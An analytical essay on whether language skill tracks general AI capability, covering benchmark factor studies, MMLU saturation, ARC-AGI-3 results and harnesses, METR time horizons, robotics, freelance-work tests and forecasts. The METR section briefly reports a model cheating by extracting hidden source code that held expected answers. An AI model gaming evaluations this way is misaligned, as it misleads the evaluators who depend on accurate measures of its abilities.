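The index gives each model a single capability score. This assumes that progress has one main dimension, which the index doesn't test. If one model is better at law and another at programming, their ranking may depend on which tests each has taken. The factor studies suggest that the assumption is a fair approximation for today's language models, so the index is a reasonable way to track their overall progress. But it can't show whether better language caused that progress or merely accompanied it.

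### What the models have in common

Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release dates can similarly produce correlations between models' benchmark scores. A model from 2025 will usually beat one from 2023 at translation, mathematics and programming, even if these abilities are unrelated.

Krakauer removed this effect by comparing each model's scores with the scores expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the general factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error included no fall at all. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Age and size therefore explain part of the pattern, but models that do well for their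 age or size on one test still tend to do so on others.

The models also learn from much the same text. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that this shared training on internet text dominates results across very different benchmarks. If so, the general factor may mostly measure how much each model has learned from the web. We would then expect language ability to correlate with other abilities, since every system in the sample acquired most of its abilities through language. These samples include no machine that learned to find its way around a building before it learned to read, so we can't use them to judge whether language would be a good indicator for such a machine.

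### What the tests have in common

Most benchmarks use written questions, so a model that reads badly will lose marks on all of them. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component explained 75% of the variation between models on eight tests in Danish. A model that knows little Danish would presumably do badly on all eight, however much it knew about their subjects. Differences in how well the models know Danish may therefore account for part of that 75%. The same could be true of tests in English, though it probably matters less there because most models are good enough at English.

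Studies that compare scores across benchmarks often leave out tests that don't depend on words. Zhu left out the only test with images because including it would have cut the sample from 96 models to at most 66. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of visual ability or speed. So we can't conclude from these studies that a model that is good with words will also be good at judging distances or picking things up.

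*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the single factor it found partly to a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. On this view, adding ten more similar tests would produce more agreement, but we would learn little more about the models.

### A language benchmark from launch to saturation

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) shows how a benchmark stops being useful as models improve. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in September 2020. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, physics and history, so despite its name it tests knowledge more than language. Random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44%, and the designers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023, and the best models passed 90% in 2024.

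Krakauer fitted a curve to the best scores over time and estimated that they would level off at 94%. Researchers who rechecked a sample of the questions in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% contained errors, including wrong answers in the key. A model that knew everything might then score only about 94%, and a model that scored higher might have memorised some of the wrong answers.

MMLU separated models well for about three years, until the best models all scored nearly the same. Such saturation is common. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, who found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

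Saturation also lowers correlations. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but we look only at models near the top of the first test, whose scores on it vary a quarter as much. The usual formula predicts a correlation of about 0.46 in this group, even though the relationship between the two abilities hasn't changed. If a language test no longer predicts which of the best models is most capable, that may just be because they all get nearly full marks.

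This makes it hard to interpret Krakauer's claim that the general factor has declined. The average correlation between four tests was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and the first component explained 92% of the variation. Among models released from September 2024 on, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length were becoming specialised. They may have been, but the later group contained only four models, and a narrower range of scores could also have lowered both figures. The 79.4% that Zhu found in 2026, with many more models and tests, also gives little sign of a lasting decline.

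Krakauer also reports that most of the tests became negatively correlated once he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the average is no evidence of specialisation, because the five tests had almost equal weight in that factor. Removing the common part from five equally weighted scores leaves remainders that must add up to about zero, which by itself makes the average correlation roughly −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative, since harder mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

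### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition of AGI from a theory of human intelligence, not from the scores of models. Their full results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 10 points available for each ability, were:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
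| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reading and writing count for 10 of the 100 points, a weight chosen for adding up the score. Their value as an indicator depends on how closely they correlate with the rest of the test. A school might give spelling a tenth of the final mark, for example, and spelling could still predict the other nine-tenths very well or not at all.

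Between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles, language improved alongside some abilities but not others. Reading and writing improved by 4 points, mathematics by 6 and reasoning by 7, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve. Someone who relied on language as an indicator would have been right to expect progress, but could not have predicted which abilities would improve. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its profile is better evidence of how unevenly abilities can improve than of what current systems lack.

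A system limited to text could score at most 80, since vision and hearing account for the other 20. The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with 90 points and none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, which would make it a poor replacement for most employees.

### Is there a single scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to ranking systems on a single scale of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as achieving goals in various environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the many possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an about equally plausible one might give a very different number.

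The ten-ability score depends on how much weight reading and writing get. GPT-5 scored all 10 points for reading and writing and 47 of the other 90. Its total would be 52% if we left reading and writing out, and 76% if we made them half the score because people do so much of their work in words. Someone who saw only these totals would form quite different views of how close the same model was to human level.

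A single scale is much easier to defend for comparing language models with one another than for comparing them with people. Models' abilities mostly rise and fall together in the factor studies, so the weight given to each ability matters little when we rank them. But an ordinary adult would score far below GPT-4 on MMLU and still remember last week's conversations, which GPT-5 could not do without help. No point on the scale that ranks language models corresponds to a typical person, so we can't use progress on that scale to measure how far a model is from human level.

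Psychologists disagree about whether even people have a single general intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that there is no such thing and that some abilities conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. A similar trade-off appeared in the 2023 study of 29 models, where training to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse text prediction.

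Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a strange mistake on one kind of task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They also conclude that excellent results on one kind of task don't show that a system has broad abilities. This second point applies to fluent conversation, unless the conversation itself requires many other kinds of tasks.

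We may still be able to measure a model's breadth even if no single intelligence underlies it. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) had proposed this a few months earlier. It distinguishes a system's generality, which is its average success over a range of tasks, from a hidden quality that causes the success. In its example, one engineer builds a robot to play handball, badminton and polo as well as possible, while another first tries to give a robot "athletic intelligence". The first engineer can succeed whether or not athletic intelligence exists. Similarly, we can count how many kinds of work a model does well without deciding what intelligence is.

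They write generality as:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the frequency of each task. The formula gives M's average score on tasks drawn at random according to Q. They add that an average isn't enough, because one model might fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails some trivial ones, so testers should also report how success changes with difficulty.

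Dhar and colleagues show that testing on more tasks makes the estimate more reliable. With 100 independent tasks, the error is about a tenth of the error with one. But this assumes that testers pick tasks at random from Q, whereas they usually pick tasks that are easy to write down and mark. Testing a model on a thousand written questions would give a very precise estimate of how well it answers written questions, but not necessarily of how well it does everything else.

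Their proposal answers the objection that measuring breadth requires belief in a single intelligence, but someone still has to choose Q. That choice largely determines how good an indicator language appears to be. A model's skill with language will probably predict its average well if Q consists mainly of office work, and less well if Q also includes cooking, nursing and repairing roofs in the proportions in which people do them.

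## Tests in games, on computers, with robots and in paid work

The most direct way to test whether a system can achieve goals is to give it some. Researchers now have language models play invented games, use computers, control robots and do jobs that clients once paid people to do. In most of these tests, the system has to carry out the solution and gets no credit for only describing it.

### Games without instructions

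The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. It is a set of 135 small games, most of them secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or what counts as winning. The player has to find out by trying things, then choose a goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go" because they wanted the games to require only what people know without schooling, such as that objects bump into each other and that some of them chase things.

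The games are therefore wordless for a person, but a language model receives each picture as text and types its moves, so it may fail because it misreads the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the difficulty to perception rather than planning, but the games' designers disagree. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% when researchers gave it a harness with a hand-built strategy, so it could evidently read that grid well enough to play.

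Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. In a preview of the test, the number of actions only broke ties, and as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. That left room for blind search. The final version gives each level this score:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the number taken by a typical person among those who completed the level. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as the person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or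 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. People can therefore solve 100% of the games as a group, but a typical person would fail some of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones.

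### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best language models could hardly play these games in March. By November, several had nearly perfect scores on the 55 secret games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
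| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, come from the same month, and the gap between them is due almost entirely to the software around the model. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at a lower effort. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it scored 98.6%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the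 history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two features its own products use, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

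Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' view that Astra's record depends on heavily optimised prompts rather than general intelligence. That seems unfair to the Provider Adapter, which supplies memory but no advice about the games. The people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter is therefore arguably the better score to compare with people's, while its 62.7% on the Standard harness is the better one to compare with other models'. Much of the press instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did too. On the Standard harness alone, the score still rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, so most of the progress can't be due to the adapter.

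The gap also shows how much a model's memory matters. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize turned its private reasoning off. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no private reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the maximum. It may have scored higher with none than with a little because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

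Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. The games contain no language, yet the model played them partly by writing. This suggests that practice with symbols can help a machine with tasks unrelated to conversation. It doesn't show that the games require language, since people may well play them without words.

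### What a perfect score is worth

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and acknowledges that they didn't. This result undermines the common claim that language models can only repeat what they have read and can't learn something new by exploring.

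The score counts actions but not computation. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus a small bonus. The score also leaves out everything the model read beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would count as experience. Astra has therefore beaten people at learning from few actions, but not at learning from little total experience.

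Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of game. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, argues that ARC's earlier puzzles were meant to reward efficient learning but ended up rewarding skill that companies could buy. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first set in 2024, at a cost of $456,000 for 100 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code, a sign that the old puzzles had entered the training data.

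The new games are harder to prepare for because ARC Prize deliberately made the secret ones different from the public ones. But a company could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, and a rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months is consistent with that. The scores are good evidence that the best models can master an unfamiliar game of this type, but weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar situations in general. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

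### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates of this horizon on more than a hundred software tasks.

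Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. A long horizon doesn't mean that a model is reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a horizon of one hour and that each doubling of a task's length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55. It would then succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

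METR put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, at 16 hours or more. That is at least a 270-fold increase, or about eight doublings, in three years.

METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is because the set contains few very long tasks and the human times for many of these are guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

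Some models also cheat, which can let them reach a goal without having the ability it was supposed to test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that no single figure meant much.

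METR has since used other evidence as well. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The precise horizon of any recent model is therefore uncertain, but the growth in horizons since GPT-4 is far too large to be explained by measurement problems.

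### What fluency failed to register

GPT-4 already wrote fluent, grammatical English in 2023. Its successors could finish tasks hundreds of times as long, but their grammar could not have improved nearly as much. This adds to the evidence from grammar tests that formal competence doesn't track progress.

Models released at about the same time show a similar gap. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released about a week later, at 2.82%. Both are chat models that write well, and a few minutes of small talk would probably not reveal which one could learn a new game. Different harnesses may explain some of the gap, but the adapter's effect on other models suggests that memory alone would not explain all of it.

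Functional competence is a better indicator of progress. Following a long specification, keeping track of a plan and explaining an error are uses of language, and a model with a horizon of 16 hours presumably does them better than GPT-4 did. A tester who set long, demanding problems in conversation might have noticed much of the growth, but would have been using language to pose the problems and measuring the ability to solve them.

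### How much came from text, and how much from reward

Someone who defends language as an indicator can reply that every system in the table is a language model. None of them learned to play games or write software from reward alone, and Sutton's prediction that systems that learn from experience will overtake those built on human knowledge has not yet come true. Perhaps predicting text gave these models most of the abilities they needed, and later training only brought those abilities out.

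The designers of ARC-AGI-3 give more credit to the training that follows pretraining. They report that models with only pretraining did badly on the first ARC puzzles, however large the models became, and still did in March 2026. Scores rose when developers taught models to reason at length before answering. But the designers say this training works best in subjects that the pretrained model already knows well and where a program can check the answers.

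In an experiment published in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on a single attempt at problems from a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The pretraining was the same before and after, so all of the improvement came from this reinforcement learning, although a model that had never read any mathematics could hardly have earned the rewards.

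Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found a reason to give pretraining more of the credit. They let models try each problem up to hundreds of times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Given enough attempts, the pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seemed mostly to make rare successes common. A model that succeeds 2% of the time is too unreliable to employ, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, since 1 − 0.98^256 is about 99%.

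These experiments used far less reinforcement learning than today's leading models probably had, so the balance may have shifted. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score, and suggests specially prepared data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

The reply therefore gives more support to the claim that text is a source of ability than to the claim that language is a measure of it. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek's model more than fourfold, although its pretraining text was unchanged. Neither the amount of that text nor the quality of the model's prose would have predicted the improvement.

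### Robots that start from language

Robots are a harder test of how much language helps, because moving a hand doesn't involve producing words. Even so, many developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from text and captioned pictures. They then train it on recordings of robots at work to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Researchers can measure what the earlier training contributes by comparing this model with the same network trained on the same recordings from a random starting point.

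Google DeepMind made this comparison in 2023 with a system called RT-2. It tested a real robot arm with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the recordings. A network with 5 billion parameters succeeded 9% of the time when trained from scratch and 42% when it started from a vision-language model. Earlier training on text and images evidently helped the network handle objects that were new to it.

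*VLM4VLA*, by Jianke Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested whether better vision-language models make better robot controllers, which matters more for an indicator. The team turned a range of these models into controllers in the same simple way and tested them on three sets of simulated tasks. Controllers built from pretrained models consistently outperformed those trained from scratch. But a model's general ability, measured by the usual tests of answering questions about pictures, poorly predicted how well it controlled the robot. Extra training on skills that seem relevant, such as pointing at objects or judging depth, didn't reliably improve control.

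The researchers traced the main weakness to the part of the model that processes images, not the part that processes language. Training the image-processing part on control data improved performance, even when they kept that part fixed afterwards.

This is similar to the results in the games and software tasks, where pretraining helped but skill with words didn't show how much a system could do. The evidence is limited because the tasks were simulated and mostly short, and the models may have been too similar in ability for a correlation to show. Neither study separates what the models learned from text and from pictures. A robot trained from scratch on far more recordings might also do much better than 9%, in which case language would be a shortcut rather than a requirement.

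### Work that clients had paid for

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI agents could do freelance work. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, video games and data displays. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

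The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Agents handed in broken files, unfinished work or work that looked amateurish. Their few successes were mainly in sound, images, writing and collecting data from the web.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-5, full marks for reading and writing. It could presumably understand most of the briefs and write well about the work it failed to do. The result is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim if language mastery means what those reading and writing tests cover. However, the jobs are not a fair sample of all work, because Mazeika's team left out those that require talking with the client, such as tutoring, where a fluent system should have the greatest advantage. The scores also predate every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table, so they don't show what agents can do now.

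More recent figures come from OpenAI's researchers, who hand much of their programming to agents. The Russian technology site iXBT reported them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

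That is rapid progress, but a model with a true horizon of 16 hours should succeed at well over half of three-hour tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these show how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He points out that test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. This is a good point, though the comparison isn't exact. As OpenAI warns, its staff may give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

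The same agents did much better on some kinds of request than others. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor the training of models and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing and 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, whereas AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. She describes a study in which models got simple sums wrong after researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small.

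Mitchell doubts that training on language alone can produce human intelligence, because people actively look for information and care about what happens, while a language model passively predicts the next word. The later ARC-AGI-3 results count against part of this argument, because Astra explored unfamiliar games and learned how they worked in fewer actions than most people needed. But Astra also had a lot of training beyond language, so its success doesn't refute Mitchell's claim about training on language alone.

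ARC-AGI-3's designers think "jagged" is an imprecise description of AI models' abilities. They think models are strong where they have plenty of knowledge and their answers can be checked automatically, and weak elsewhere. This would explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming. It also suggests that models will have trouble with work whose quality only an expert can judge.

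Choosing which research ideas to pursue is work of that kind. iXBT reports that, according to OpenAI's specialists, people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while agents helped to carry them out. One researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ideas. Another thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

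## Surveys and forecasts

For decades, researchers have drawn conclusions about machine intelligence from how machines use language. Some recorded their views in surveys, essays or bets, and a few of these are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. 480 people completed it, and the paper reports the answers of the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of everyone who had published that much.

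| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Some model that also had images or data from sensors could do so | 67% |
| Text-only tests can in principle measure how well a model understands language | 36% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI | 57% |
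| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |

About half the respondents rejected the first statement, even though it only requires that some possible model could understand in some sense. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" and "AGI" undefined and asked people to use whatever definitions they preferred. Two respondents could therefore give opposite answers while expecting the same behaviour from future models.

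The difference between the first and third answers matters for whether language is a valid indicator. Since 51% thought a model could learn to understand from text but only 36% thought text-only tests could measure this, at least about 15% believed the first and not the second. These respondents distinguished between text as a source of ability and text as a measure of it, as the later results on reinforcement learning also suggest we should.

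The sample was not very representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 61% of Americans agreed with the first statement, compared with 31% of Europeans. If Americans are given a weight of 35% and the agreement rate within each group stays the same, overall agreement falls from 51% to about 46%. Both figures show a divided field, but they don't establish which side was right.

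Respondents also guessed how others would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. People who were completely confident in their guesses were no more accurate than the rest. So a claim about what "most researchers think" about language models deserves little weight unless it cites a survey.

### AI researchers in 2025

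The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed a wider group about AGI for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 53% were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

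That headline is narrower than the question, which asked about scaling up all current approaches, not just language models. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a language model with a few new parts to reach human level.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was between these, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. People who pick a topic may also have stronger views on it than people who skip it.

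It is hard to say whether the 76% were right. AI systems have improved enormously since March 2025, but developers have changed their training methods and harnesses as well as the size of their models, and a sceptic could count those changes as the new ideas that scaling lacked. It is easier to check the view of the 61.8% who said that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic AI, meaning methods that apply explicit rules to symbols. Four months after the report came out, language models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary prose. Mathematics is only one part of reasoning, but explicit rules should have helped most there.

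These surveys are good evidence of what researchers believed and how little they agreed, but weaker evidence about AI itself. Knowing how to build a translation system doesn't make someone good at predicting what a much larger one will do, and most respondents had rarely had such predictions scored for accuracy.

### Hanson on a model that babbled

The economist Robin Hanson gave a more detailed judgement in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. He thought that language had evolved to let people think together, and that people also judge one another's abilities by small language tasks, such as answering a question. These tasks are a good guide only if nobody trains for them. PaLM had done impressively on many of them, but Hanson thought it still basically "babbles" and couldn't think with a person.

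He doubted that more parameters and data would fix this. He suggested training a model to talk to itself in a way that made it better at other tasks, though he said he didn't know how to do this. He wrote that he would take notice when the main improvements in broadly fluent systems came from such inner monologues or from thinking together on useful tasks. He didn't expect to see that for a long time.

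Less than two and a half years later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's experiment soon showed how much this kind of training could improve a model. One of Hanson's readers had objected that a model talking to itself needs a way to check whether it is making progress. Developers solved this by starting with problems whose answers a program can check.

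Hanson was therefore largely right about what was missing and wrong about how long it would take. He could reply that he had imagined a monologue that kept updating the system indefinitely, whereas today's models usually reason without changing their parameters. But his case is a problem for the view that early fluency is worthless, because developers went on to teach models much like PaLM to reason, even though PaLM's babble was a poor measure of thought.

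### Yudkowsky on addition

In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined people who could add by instinct but didn't know how they did it. Their experts on "artificial addition" would propose giving a machine a vast network of facts about numbers, or teaching it to read so that it could find sums on the web. Yudkowsky thought such proposals avoided the real problem, which was that nobody understood addition. He was making the same point about intelligence.

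After language models succeeded by learning from the web, a reader went back to this essay to work out why it hadn't prepared him for them. He concluded that its comparison works only if intelligence, like addition, is simpler than language. If some compact principle lies behind everything minds do, we would expect someone to build a simple general mind before a fluent machine. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities that includes language, language should be easier to build than the whole, and we would expect fluent machines first. Fluent machines did come first, which he took as evidence that intelligence is a bundle of abilities.

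The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain why fluent machines came before general minds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both views start out equally likely, and that fluent machines had an 80% chance of coming first if intelligence is a bundle and a 20% chance if it has a simple core. Seeing them come first then raises the probability of the bundle view from 50% to 80%. But companies had trillions of words of free text to train on and no comparable data for general minds. If that gave fluent machines a 60% chance of coming first even if intelligence has a simple core, the probability of the bundle view rises only to 57%.

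Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had been writing about understanding, not about what would work. A language model's ability to add doesn't explain addition, just as evolution produced intelligent people without explaining intelligence. This is a fair defence of the essay's main point, but not of the impression many readers took from it, that a machine trained on text would make no progress.

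If the bundle view is right, fluency is an early milestone that machines will reach before they have every ability in the bundle. The reader concluded, perhaps correctly, that language isn't AI-complete but may still be one of the best ways to reach general intelligence, because people have written down so much of their knowledge.

Other forecasters have measured progress by how well models predict English text. *Forecasting progress in language models* compares this performance with estimates of how predictable English is, to chart progress toward "human-level language modeling". But when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary web text in 2022, the people did worse than even fairly small language models. By this standard, machines had passed human level while they were still making elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

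### A bet on two-hour interviews

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The stakes were $20,000, for charity. They wrote much stricter rules than Turing had. Three judges each interview three people and one machine, for two hours each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and place at least as high as two of the three people in the judges' rankings.

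Kapor argued that people know the world through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine that had only read about such experience would be recognizable as a machine. He conceded that a machine might get a perfect score on a school examination or win a television quiz. Kurzweil thought that passing the Turing test required the full range of human intelligence, and he expected rapid growth in computing power and a detailed understanding of the brain to produce a machine that had it.

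Language models have beaten real people in games of 5 and 15 minutes, but with casual judges. A two-hour interview at the pace of the 15-minute games would allow nearly 90 questions. The hypothetical system described earlier, which fails at 5% of subjects, would have about a 1% chance of getting through that many random questions without exposing a gap, compared with 57% in 15 minutes.

Kurzweil may well win the bet, since three years remain and models are improving quickly. If he does, it will probably be with a machine that learned from text and was built with little of the detailed brain research he was counting on, so the result would support his date more than his reasoning. It would also count against Kapor's view that only a creature with a body can talk convincingly about having one, but it wouldn't show that the machine could do the things people do with their bodies.

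### The "weakly general AI" question

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must pass four tests that the question's author thought a typical college graduate could easily complete.

| Requirement | Best-known evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Models pass fairly short tests with casual judges |
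| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Google reported about 91% for PaLM 2 in 2023 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it met the condition on training data |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | An OpenAI system reached all 24 in some runs in 2018, after far more play |
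| Do all of this as one system that can, for example, explain its answers | Chatbots can explain their answers, but these results come from different systems |

Models clearly meet the Winograd requirement. They also have the ability to meet the mathematics requirement, because a score of 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016 and models have since advanced to olympiad problems.

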